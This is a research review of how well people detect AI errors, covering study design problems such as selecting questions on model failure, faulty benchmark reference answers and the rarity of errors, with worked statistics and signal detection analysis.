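Some of the withheld answers may reflect low effort more than participants' awareness that they didn't know the answer. The researchers counted blank responses and random typing as withheld, as well as statements such as "I don't know". To finish quickly, an unpaid participant without the AI could leave the box empty, while one with the AI could copy its answer. In Study 2, the unpaid group without AI withheld only 17% of answers, and the researchers suspected that asking about confidence had encouraged people to guess.

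At least one of the saved AI answers was correct by the researchers' own answer key, which accepts "green" as the turtle's colour. A second, which described the football uniform as white with dark blue trim, could also count because the key accepts "white". Someone who copied every saved answer would have scored about 6% if only the first counted, or 11% if both did. Unpaid participants with the AI scored between 7% and 11%, close to what they would have scored by copying every answer. Paid participants scored between 14% and 17%, so some of them probably used their own memory or another source.

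Marcoccia and colleagues also put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026. All three got Monica's vehicle wrong. It is a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo, but GPT-5.5 gave her a scooter, Gemini wrote that she had no car of her own and Claude named a different Toyota. By the researchers' key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini each answered the other five questions correctly, and Claude answered three of them correctly. Claude called the turtle purple and declined to name one particular animal for the figurehead of the pirates' ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. Someone who asked any of these models the six questions would have seen far fewer errors than the participants did. The researchers said they were not trying to estimate how accurate AI assistants are.

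They acknowledge that all the questions concerned visual details in films, although they see no reason why the effect should be confined to that subject. They also acknowledge that the payments were small and that they did not record whether participants looked for answers elsewhere. Nobody, they say, has tested whether people stop withholding answers to the same degree when the AI is usually right. This gap matters most for the argument about judgement, because following the AI would be sensible in that situation.

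### Could participants have known that the AI was unreliable?

A decision can be reasonable and still turn out badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example of someone who sees a weather forecast and takes an umbrella on a day that stays dry. To say that this person decided badly, researchers would have to show that leaving the umbrella at home was the better choice given the forecast. Study participants therefore need to know how researchers will score their decisions and have some basis for judging how likely each outcome is. Hullman and colleagues found that, of 39 recent studies that drew conclusions about flawed decisions with AI assistance, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

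The payment rule in the film experiments makes it possible to work out what a participant should have done. If *p* is the probability that an answer is right, then

expected payment = $0.10 × *p* − $0.10 × (1 − *p*) = $0.10 × (2*p* − 1)

A participant who remembers nothing about the film should copy the AI's answer if they think it has a more than 50% chance of being right, and otherwise decline to answer. Someone who believes that the AI is right 80% of the time expects to gain 6 cents from each copied answer, while someone who knows that it is right only 6% of the time expects to lose about 9 cents.

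Marcoccia and colleagues told the paid participants how the payments worked, but they don't report that participants ever learned how accurate the AI was or whether their own answers were right. In Study 2, paid participants with the AI had an average confidence of 73.5, so they apparently expected to make money. Under the payment rule, they would have lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with 7 cents for paid participants without the AI. They badly misjudged this AI, but someone used to the models that answered most of these questions correctly could reasonably have expected it to do well.

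The paid participants without the AI did not follow the best strategy either. Their average confidence was 37.7, yet they withheld only 21% of their answers. Even if they had no confidence in the answers they withheld, their average confidence in the others was below 50, so many of them must have answered when, by their own estimate, declining would have paid better. The fall in withheld answers therefore does not measure how far the AI moved people from the best strategy.

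Participants had some clues that the AI was unreliable. One saved answer gave the role of Monica to Monica Bellucci instead of Paola Cortellesi. Anyone who knew the film could have caught this, but the participants in most of the studies lived in the United States, where the film is presumably little known. Some people also had memories that contradicted the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that the drop in correct answers means some people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right.

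Giving up a remembered answer for the AI's can be sensible if the memory is vague. In the unpaid groups without the AI, participants were right on only 33% to 41% of the questions they attempted. If their uncertain memories were no better than that, they had reason to prefer the AI's answer as long as they believed the AI was right more than about 40% of the time. People who clearly remembered a white and red uniform had much less reason to accept that it was blue. But the researchers did not collect participants' own answers before showing them the AI's, so the data cannot be used to tell whether the people who gave up their answers had vague memories or clear ones.

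The film experiments therefore do not establish that people judge badly when they follow the AI systems they normally use. If participants could tell that the AI was unreliable, they judged badly by following it, but this does not show that they would judge badly with an AI that is usually right. If they could not tell, they would probably have followed a reliable AI too, which would have been sensible.

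The best evidence that unpaid participants could have done better is that paid participants, who saw the same AI answers or could ask for them, got more questions right. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that access to an AI reduces people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability. That may be right, but some paid participants could have searched the internet for the answers.

People who accept a false answer are misinformed even if they had good reason to accept it, but whether they had good reason affects what would help them. Guo and colleagues suggest that people with mistaken beliefs about an AI's accuracy may need better information about it, while people who know how accurate it is but do not think carefully may need incentives or an interface that makes them think. If the film participants held a reasonable but mistaken belief about the AI, telling them where it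 fails would probably help more than urging them to think harder.

### Errors that participants could have checked

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly controlled whether the AI was right and used puzzles that participants could solve for themselves. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and test-takers must work out the price of the ball. Many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Participants can check this kind of answer with simple arithmetic, unlike the answer to a trivia question about the colour of a turtle in a film.

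Participants with AI access could consult GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the tempting wrong answer to a random selection of questions and the right answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. The experiments therefore did not need questions that GPT-4o would get wrong on its own.

In the first study, with 359 people, participants without the AI got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the AI was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, although they consulted it on only slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they were somewhat better than chance at telling the two apart. The film experiments could not have shown this because almost all of the AI's answers in them were wrong.

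Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across their three studies, participants who consulted a wrong AI submitted its answer 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave classify all of these cases as surrender. This probably overstates how many people failed to think. Many people find the planted answer tempting anyway, and more than half of the answers from participants without the AI were wrong. Some participants may have worked through a puzzle, reached the tempting answer themselves and then seen the AI give the same one. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm the wrong AI did.

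They also acknowledge that deferring to an AI is not inherently irrational and can be the best policy when the AI performs better than people do. Even in the first study, access to the AI did no harm overall. The midpoint between 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, higher than the 45.8% people managed alone. Participants who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers, as one would expect if they were acting on their beliefs about its reliability.

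In a second study, participants followed wrong answers about as often with a limit of 30 seconds per question (72.3%) as without one (74.6%). But in the analysis of all three studies, people who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one under time pressure.

The third study, with 450 people, came closer to providing the information that Hullman and colleagues require. One group earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. When they consulted the AI, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. The paid group also followed slightly more of the AI's right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were more selective rather than just more suspicious. Part of the improvement probably came from working harder on the puzzles, since the paid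 group also did much better on the one question everyone answered without the AI (64.2% against 42.4%).

Even with payment and feedback, participants got only 45.5% of questions right when the AI was set to give wrong answers, about 19 percentage points below their score without the AI. They had a reason to be careful, a way to check the answers and a chance to learn that the AI made mistakes. This makes the gap better evidence of poor judgement than anything in the film experiments, although it includes the first few questions, before participants could have learned much about the AI. Because Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, they could not tell which mattered more. Marcoccia and colleagues used payment without feedback and found a smaller improvement, but their payments were lower and their questions much harder to check.

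## How selecting on failure changes the question set

Marcoccia and colleagues picked their film questions because they expected an AI to get them wrong. This supplies errors, but it also changes the question set in other ways. Questions that a model gets wrong tend to be hard for people as well. Some answers are marked wrong only because the reference answer is incorrect, and others are one-time misses on questions the model usually answers correctly. The set also reflects the weaknesses of one model at the time of testing. Any of these can shift the detection rate, even if participants' ability to spot errors stays the same.

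### Questions that are hard for people too

People who know the answer to a question can recognise a wrong reply immediately, while others have to notice something odd in the reply or check it elsewhere. If models and people struggle with the same questions, a study that selects questions a model got wrong will mostly test people on questions they could not have answered themselves.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this overlap with 416 raters and 3,957 items. To test whether combining human and AI judgements works better than either alone, they needed tasks on which both make mistakes. They reviewed more than forty benchmarks, tried the promising ones on a screening model and kept only datasets on which it scored below 70%. They excluded a set of programs with hidden backdoors because the model scored 95.8% on it. The eight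 remaining datasets include factual questions, reasoning puzzles, plans that an AI agent might carry out unsafely and conversations in which an AI may be lying.

Three raters answered each item without AI help, and the researchers treated their most common answer as a committee's answer. These committees were about as accurate as Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and often failed on the same items.

| | Committee right | Committee wrong | Total |
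|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 49.8% | 15.5% | 65.3% |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| Total | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |

Committees were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet missed and about 76% of those it got right. Both were wrong on 22% of items, compared with the roughly 13% expected if they had made their mistakes independently.

The 36.7% measures how much these raters knew or could work out without any AI influence. It is not a detection rate, because they never saw Sonnet's answers. Other raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and each with a short reason. Their committees were right on only 20.6% of the items that Sonnet missed, while their accuracy on the other items rose by 7.3 percentage points. When Google's Gemini instead split each task into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers, accuracy on the items Gemini missed was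 21.8%, compared with 36.2% without help.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational because their records do not show that they assigned raters to conditions at random. They also sorted items by the answers the models gave on their own, which sometimes differed from the suggestions raters saw. On two datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting. The fall to 20.6% therefore suggests that assistance led raters towards the model's mistakes, but does not show how often they accepted an error they were shown.

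The overlap also depends on why a model fails. Shi and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on the same datasets. On 240 factual benchmark questions that call for web search, Qwen was right 7.9% of the time and unassisted committees 80.4%. Their results imply that the committees were right on about 80% of the questions Qwen missed, nearly the same as on the few it got right. On 238 reasoning questions, the committees were right on about 27% of those Qwen missed and 58% of the rest. The instructions did not clearly forbid looking up answers, so raters may have done so for the factual questions. If a model misses a question because it cannot recall a fact that anyone can find online, people may still answer it correctly.

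An earlier experiment shows how shared difficulty can distort a comparison between right and wrong AI answers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The dataset's writers had tried to fool other people, so the claims were adversarial towards people, not ChatGPT. Different groups of workers received different kinds of help. ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

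| Help that participants received | Accuracy on claims ChatGPT judged correctly | Accuracy on claims ChatGPT judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations were 52 percentage points less accurate when ChatGPT was wrong than when it was right. But people with no help were also 12 points less accurate on the claims that ChatGPT misjudged, so the explanations cannot account for the whole gap. A fairer measure of the harm is the difference between the two groups on those claims, where accuracy was 49% without help and 35% with explanations. That difference is uncertain, since each group had only 16 people and made only about 70 judgements of those claims.

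Researchers can address this by having a separate group answer every question without the AI, as Si and colleagues did, or by using assigned correctness. Making the questions easier would be a mistake in a study of ordinary use, because the AI errors users encounter there are probably also on questions they find hard. A study that planted errors in answers to easy questions could make people look much better at detecting errors than they are.

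### Correct answers marked as failures

Some of a model's apparent failures are correct answers marked wrong because the reference answer is wrong. These cases make up a small share of a random sample but a larger share of a set selected on failure, because researchers discard the questions on which the model and the reference agree.

Suppose 3% of the reference answers in a set of 1,000 questions are wrong, the model is truly right 91% of the time, and the two are unrelated. The model gives 90 wrong answers. It also gives about 27 correct answers that do not match a faulty reference, so the researchers count 117 failures, of which 23% are correct answers. With *a* for the model's true accuracy and *r* for the share of references that are wrong,

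share of apparent failures that are correct = *a* × *r* ÷ (*a* × *r* + 1 − *a*)

The share of apparent failures caused by faulty references is about 7% for a model that is right 70% of the time and 60% for one that is right 98% of the time. These figures assume that both models are graded against the same references and that a wrong answer never matches a wrong reference. Better models make the problem worse because they have fewer real failures, while the number of faulty references stays the same.

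When an answer marked as wrong is actually correct, participants who accept it appear to have missed an error. Suppose a participant flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 23% of the supposed errors are correct, the participant will flag 48.5% of the set (0.77 × 60% + 0.23 × 10%), and the study will understate their detection rate by 11.5 percentage points.

An error rate of 3% among references is realistic for a carefully built benchmark. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had another person answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions from it. An automatic grader marked 56 of this person's answers as wrong. The researchers traced 28 of these to mistakes by the grader or the person, and the other 28 to problems with the questions or references. Some questions were ambiguous, such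 as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. For others, such as when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve, reputable sources disagreed. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the benchmark's questions correctly, so by the formula above only about 2% of its apparent failures would have been correct answers.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found a higher rate of problems in a smaller version of the benchmark. They first cut it from 4,326 questions to 1,218 by removing near-duplicates and balancing the subjects, among other steps. When choosing between similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all answered wrongly. They then removed 145 of the 1,218 (12%) because the questions were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. The preference for failures may explain part of the rise from 3% to 12%, but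 the two teams also used different standards, so the figures are not directly comparable.

On older benchmarks that models have nearly mastered, faulty questions can cause more of the recorded failures than real model errors do. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked questions from fifteen benchmarks and concluded that, for most of them, more than half of the models' failures came from faulty reference answers or badly written questions. In one question, someone has 14 bags of cookies with 28 cookies in total, and the model must say how many bags of cookies the person has. The reference answer was 2. In a study that used this question, a model's correct answer of 14 would count as an error that participants should reject.

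The models still made real errors after the cleaning. Most models misread a sentence saying that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", taking "it" to mean the pen rather than the coffee. Researchers therefore have to check each failure on an easy benchmark rather than assume the benchmark is at fault.

When strong models fail a question, there is particular reason to suspect the question or its reference answer. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) gave about 21,000 benchmark questions to 114 models and flagged those on which more capable models were less likely than weaker ones to match the reference. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong reference or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others. But GPT-5.4 judged each reference by weighing the verdicts of several strong models, so the test partly compared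 strong models' opinions with each other, and the 81% may be too high.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used two datasets of news summaries, with labels that recorded whether each summary contained anything its article did not support. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same summaries, and human adjudicators then made the final decision on cases in which at least one model disagreed with the label. When both models disagreed with the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases (71%) on one dataset and 55 of 63 (87%) on the other.

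On the smaller dataset, GPT-5 Mini made 33 apparent errors out of 235, and the adjudicators judged 16 of those answers to be right. They judged 21 of Gemini's 29 apparent errors to be right. These proportions are far higher than in the worked example, probably in part because people can reasonably disagree about whether an article supports a summary. The two adjudicators also co-wrote the study, and they saw the models' reasons before deciding. Si and colleagues found that people often follow a model's wrong explanation, so some of these reversals may be cases of overreliance.

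Marking can go wrong even when the reference answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the automatic graders used in training models, describes an audit of 226,000 answers that a grader had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, and most of those differed from the reference only in language, formatting or notation. Haas and colleagues give a harder case. The reference answer says the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour, and a model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. Whether this is an error depends on how much precision the researchers require, which participants have no way of knowing.

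Wrong reference labels can also make people and models appear to struggle with the same questions, because both are marked wrong when they give the right answer. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of the labels in each dataset to be correct. If 10% were wrong, regardless of the item's difficulty, and no answer matched a wrong label, committees would have been right on just over half of the items that Sonnet really missed, instead of 36.7%. That is still well below the 76% for items Sonnet got right, so wrong labels could explain part of the overlap between human and model errors, but not all of it.

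The remedy is to check the references both when building the original set and after selecting questions from it. The second check need not take much work, because the final set is usually small. Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) describes a less laborious check of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, in which another model answers the questions that two models missed and its answers are compared with the references. If that model also disagrees with a reference, however, it may be making the same mistake as the first two. For a study of error detection, it would be safer to have two people research each question without seeing the AI's answer, and to drop any question on which they disagree.

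### Failures that do not recur

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so researchers who select the questions it fails on a single attempt keep some that it rarely gets wrong. On a second attempt the model will do better on the selected questions, an effect called regression to the mean.

Suppose a model fails 90% of the time on one question in ten and 5% of the time on the rest. On a first attempt at 1,000 questions, it will fail on about 90 of the 100 hard ones and 45 of the 900 easy ones. If the researchers keep these 135 questions and ask them again, the model will fail on about 81 of the hard ones and two of the easy ones, which is only about 62% of the set.

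The effect of selecting on failure depends on whether participants see live answers or replayed ones, which the researchers saved when they selected the questions. In this example, 38% of the live answers will be right, but all the replayed answers will be wrong. The choice also affects which errors participants see, as calculated below for the same 1,000 questions.

| How participants get the AI's answers | Share of answers that are wrong | Share of the errors that come from easy questions |
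|---|---|---|
| Live answers to all 1,000 questions | 13.5% | 33% |
| Live answers to questions that failed once | 62% | 3% |
| Replayed wrong answers to questions that failed once | 100% | 33% |
| Live answers to questions that failed three times in a row | 90% | under 0.1% |

If people asked the model all 1,000 questions, a third of the errors they saw would be on easy questions, even though it seldom fails on those. Replaying the failures from a single attempt preserves that proportion. If participants instead ask the selected questions live, they see almost no errors on easy ones, because the model now answers nearly all of those correctly. The live study looks more natural to participants, but its share of errors on easy questions is less like that of ordinary use.

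This matters if people detect errors on easy and hard questions at different rates. If participants detect 50% of the errors on easy questions and 20% of those on hard ones, they would detect 30% of the errors across all 1,000 questions. They would also detect 30% in the replayed study, but only about 21% in the live study of questions the AI had failed once.

Requiring several failures in a row makes a live study more predictable, but it also raises the share of selected questions with faulty reference answers. If the reference is wrong, a model that consistently gives the right answer is marked wrong every time. Suppose 3% of the references in the example are wrong, spread evenly over hard and easy questions, and the model's answer never matches a wrong reference. About 19% of the questions marked wrong once would then have a faulty reference, compared with about 30% of those marked wrong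 three times in a row. Filtering out chance results this way therefore makes it more important to check the references.

Wei and colleagues confirmed that answers vary between attempts by asking several models each SimpleQA question 100 times. The more often a model gave its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. Wrong answers were therefore less stable on average, although the tests do not give a rate at which failures recur. A user who asked again would sometimes have got a different answer. This contradiction could warn the user that the answer was unreliable, but a participant who sees only one saved answer cannot discover it.

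Replay also has practical advantages. Si and colleagues generated ChatGPT's explanations before their experiment, at the lowest randomness setting, and labelled each one right or wrong by hand. Everyone who received the explanation of a given claim saw the same text. In a live study, researchers have to score whatever each participant received, and the number of errors differs from person to person.

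Researchers can keep the control that replay gives them and still show participants a realistic mix of errors. They could put every question in the original pool to the model 20 times, save all the wrong answers and draw from those at random. A question the model got wrong 18 times would then be 18 times as likely to supply an error as one it got wrong once. If they also published how often the model got each question wrong, readers could see whether participants did worse on questions it often got wrong than on those it rarely did.

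### Failures of one model at one time

Even a failure that recurs on every attempt may disappear when the user switches to another model, though models of the same period share many failures. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60 on the held-out test items, compared with 0.41 between people's and models' errors. If the two models were about equally accurate on those items, each missed nearly three quarters of what the other missed. Faulty reference answers probably explain some of the agreement, since two models that give the same correct answer will both be marked wrong if the reference is wrong.

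SimpleQA offers another test, because its writers saw answers only from OpenAI models. Wei and colleagues also gave Anthropic's models the questions to see whether the questions were hard for other systems.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% |

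Wei and colleagues point out that the questions were hard for the Claude models too. But for a study of error detection, the last two columns matter more than the first. GPT-4o nearly always answered, so when it didn't know the answer, it usually made an error that a user would have to catch. Claude 3 Haiku knew far less but gave only a third as many wrong answers, because it usually declined to answer, which left no error to detect. Researchers who take failures from one model and study people using another therefore need to know how often the second model gives a wrong answer, not just how often it fails to give the right one.

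Evidence on newer models is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model, still failed many SimpleQA questions a year after the benchmark appeared. Haas and colleagues reported in 2025 that it scored 55.1% on the original version, on a measure that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The film questions became easier sooner, with two newer models answering five of the six correctly. Most failures can disappear over several years. According to Vendrow and colleagues, the best models scored 6.2% on the mathematics benchmark MATH when it was new and over 90% by early 2025. Obscure facts may stay difficult for longer than problems that better reasoning can solve, but these comparisons are too few to establish how quickly questions generally become easier.

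As models improve, the subjects they get wrong also change. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked for types of question that users could learn to be wary of. They grouped 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each required and identified the groups in which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, with 11.2% of its errors. A participant who had learned to distrust the older model on those five skills would have been needlessly suspicious of the newer one on most of them. GPT-4o's remaining errors were also more scattered, so its users would have had fewer warning signs to learn.

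The way people search for failures also affects the kinds of error in a study. In SimpleQA, 32.8% of the questions ask for a date and 24.1% for a person's name. Haas and colleagues found 119 questions about the founding dates of municipalities in Colombia, and suspected that the question writers' incentives had encouraged such repetition. The writers needed questions that caused failures, so a writer who found a subject that reliably did so had reason to use it again.

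Errors of this kind leave readers little to notice. One of the Colombian questions asks when Motavita was founded, and the reference answer is 1816. An answer of 1826 would sound equally plausible, and almost nobody could reject it without looking it up. Readers can sometimes detect errors in longer answers because the answers contradict themselves. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, this was the most common reason (40.7% of cases) that participants judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation from ChatGPT. SimpleQA questions call for a single short fact, which leaves much less room for contradiction. A low detection rate on such questions may therefore be weak evidence of how well people catch faulty reasoning or bad advice in a long reply.

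Researchers can limit the effects of ageing by retesting the selected questions on the current model shortly before the study and reporting the model's version and the date. To avoid depending on one system's weaknesses, they can draw failures from several models and report the detection rate separately for each. An uneven mix of subjects takes more work to correct. Haas and colleagues made their set more varied by allowing only one question per source document, removing near-duplicates and balancing the types of answer. But they wanted the benchmark to remain difficult, so when choosing between questions they repeatedly favoured those that leading models had failed. Researchers studying error detection could balance the subjects in the same way and then choose at random within each one, to add variety without selecting on failure again.

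## How the share of wrong answers changes participants' behaviour

A detection rate also depends on how many right answers participants see alongside the wrong ones. Two studies could use the same 20 wrong answers to the same questions, but one could mix them with 20 right answers and the other with 180. The errors would be equally hard to spot, but participants in the first study would have far more reason to expect one. If they realised this, they would probably object more readily, and the first study would report a higher detection rate. The share of wrong answers can therefore distort a result even if the questions are well chosen.

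### Ability and suspicion

In signal detection theory, sensitivity (d′) is a person's ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, and the criterion (c) is how suspicious they must be before they object.

Signal detection theory treats suspicion as a quantity that varies from answer to answer. Wrong answers arouse more of it on average, but some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. In the simplest version, suspicion follows one bell curve for right answers and another of equal width for wrong answers. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. The person objects when suspicion exceeds a threshold, c, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means the person is reluctant to object.

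*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper about when language models act, gives the standard formulas for calculating both from observed rates. In them, z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 77% becomes about 0.75:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate))

Someone who wants to give as many correct verdicts as possible should object whenever an answer is more likely to be wrong than right. With *p* for the error share, an answer that arouses suspicion *x* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*) × e^(d′*x*) of being wrong. The odds are even when *x* equals

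c = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) ÷ d′

The table applies this criterion to a person with a d′ of 1.5.

| Error share | Criterion | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts if the person accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 77% | 23% | 77% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.92 | 43% | 5% | 85% | 80% |
| 10% | 1.46 | 24% | 1% | 91% | 90% |
| 5% | 1.96 | 11% | 0.3% | 95.3% | 95% |

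The person's ability is the same in every row. The detection rate falls from 77% at an error share of 50% to 24% at an error share of 10% only because an objection is less likely to be correct when errors are rarer. Someone who kept objecting as readily as before would catch about 8 of the 10 errors in 100 answers, but would also reject about 20 right answers.

This calculation treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed error is *k* times as bad, the best criterion becomes ln((1 − *p*)/(*kp*)) ÷ d′. At an error share of 10%, a person who considers a missed error nine times as bad should use a criterion of 0, which again catches 77% of errors.

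If a study reports both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, readers can calculate d′, which should carry over to a different error share better than the detection rate does. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists, in its table of earlier studies, one chatbot experiment that scored participants this way, using a difficult quiz that mixed hallucinated and correct answers. Readers cannot calculate d′ for the film-question experiments because participants saw almost no correct answers.

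All this assumes that expecting more errors changes the criterion and leaves d′ alone. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this assumption on language models, which had to judge whether texts were written by AI after being told that either 20% or 80% of them were. In many of the 72 comparisons, a model gave the same answer to nearly every text, which makes both measures hard to interpret. In the other 14, the criterion shifted reliably every time and d′ only three times. The assumption held approximately for these models, but it may not hold for people, who can also get bored or stop paying attention.

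### People miss rare targets

Most of the evidence on people comes from visual search, in which participants look for a target, such as a weapon in an image of a bag. Wolfe and colleagues were the first to examine how a target's rarity affects such searches. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

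The low-prevalence effect matters in cancer screening, where targets are much rarer than in most experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, while a standard search experiment has a target in half its trials. Radiologists miss an estimated 20% to 40% of breast cancers at initial screening, according to *The message matters*, which cites clinical research identifying rarity as one cause. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs in airport screeners and drivers, and that many attempts to reduce it have had little success.

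Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed two experiments that kept the questions nearly fixed. Students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. Both experiments drew on the same 300 images but varied the share of blasts between blocks of trials. The students knew the share before each block and received no feedback after the practice trials. As the share rose, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms. When 10% of the images showed blasts, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts.

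Taking a majority vote among seven students made the misses at 10% slightly more common. Voting helps when each person is usually right, but these students were wrong about blasts more than half the time, and in similar ways. Asking several users to review the same answer from a reliable chatbot may be similarly unhelpful if they all expect its answers to be right.

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes two possible causes: people need more evidence before they report a target, and they stop searching too soon. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the misses mainly to lapses of attention. Their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, is based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

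The reason people miss more errors when errors are rare affects what a study of AI errors can measure. If rarity only makes people need more evidence before they call an answer wrong, a study with many errors can still correctly measure their ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. But rarity may also make people read less carefully. For example, a user who has received twenty good answers in a row may stop opening the sources. In that case, people will be worse at telling wrong answers from right ones in ordinary use, and the study will overstate their ability as well as their detection rate.

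The effect can also reverse. In *Hip fracture or not?*, medical practitioners looked for fractures in X-rays. When fractures were rare, specialists such as radiologists became more reluctant to report one, as expected, but doctors and dentists from other fields reported more of them. People who ask a chatbot about something they don't know are closer to the second group, so researchers should not assume that every user responds to rare errors as a trained screener would.

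AI assistance adds another influence, because the reader sees the AI's verdict as well as the image. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists looked for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays. On four abnormal images that the researchers had set the AI to call normal, the radiologists missed 2.7% of the abnormalities without the AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% with it, depending on how the AI's results were presented. These figures come from only four images, and the researchers did not vary how often the AI was wrong. But the radiologists found most of these abnormalities without the AI, so their misses with it reflect their trust in the AI more than their ability to see the abnormalities.

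### Experiments that vary how often an AI is wrong

Two experiments from 2026 studied systems closer to chatbots, although neither measured whether the share of errors changed how often participants detected them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 US adults watch an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The researchers randomly set the number of failed attempts at one, three or five. Participants guessed the outcome of each attempt, saw the result and later received a summary of the tool's performance. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 for each diagram it drew correctly.

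The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Participants noticed the failures but lowered their bids less than the results warranted. Someone who accepted the tool's success rate as accurate and cared only about expected winnings would have bid about $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, a drop of 20 cents compared with the participants' 6. Participants' doubts about their own prompts could explain part of this gap.

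It made no significant difference whether the tool had failed on simple or complex diagrams. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to do more damage, because they are more surprising. If chatbot users react the same way, the number of errors in a study may affect their trust more than whether those errors occur on easy or hard questions.

Participants in that experiment saw every failure, but some of those in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) had to find the errors themselves. The researchers ran two experiments with ten statements about visits to an online shop. All ten were right in the first experiment, and they changed four to include mistakes in the second. In each experiment, 30 people saw only the statements, 30 also saw computer code and 30 saw the steps of the analysis, with any error highlighted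 in red. All participants then rated the chatbot's reliability from −3 to +3.

| What participants saw | Reliability rating, no statements wrong | Reliability rating, four of ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.10 | 1.37 |
| Statements and code | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| Statements and analysis, errors highlighted | 2.60 | 0.77 |

People who saw only the statements rated the chatbot no lower when 40% of the statements were wrong. They rated the wrong statements as more accurate, on average, than the right ones (1.63 against 1.11). Nothing they saw revealed the errors, so they had no way to learn that the chatbot was unreliable.

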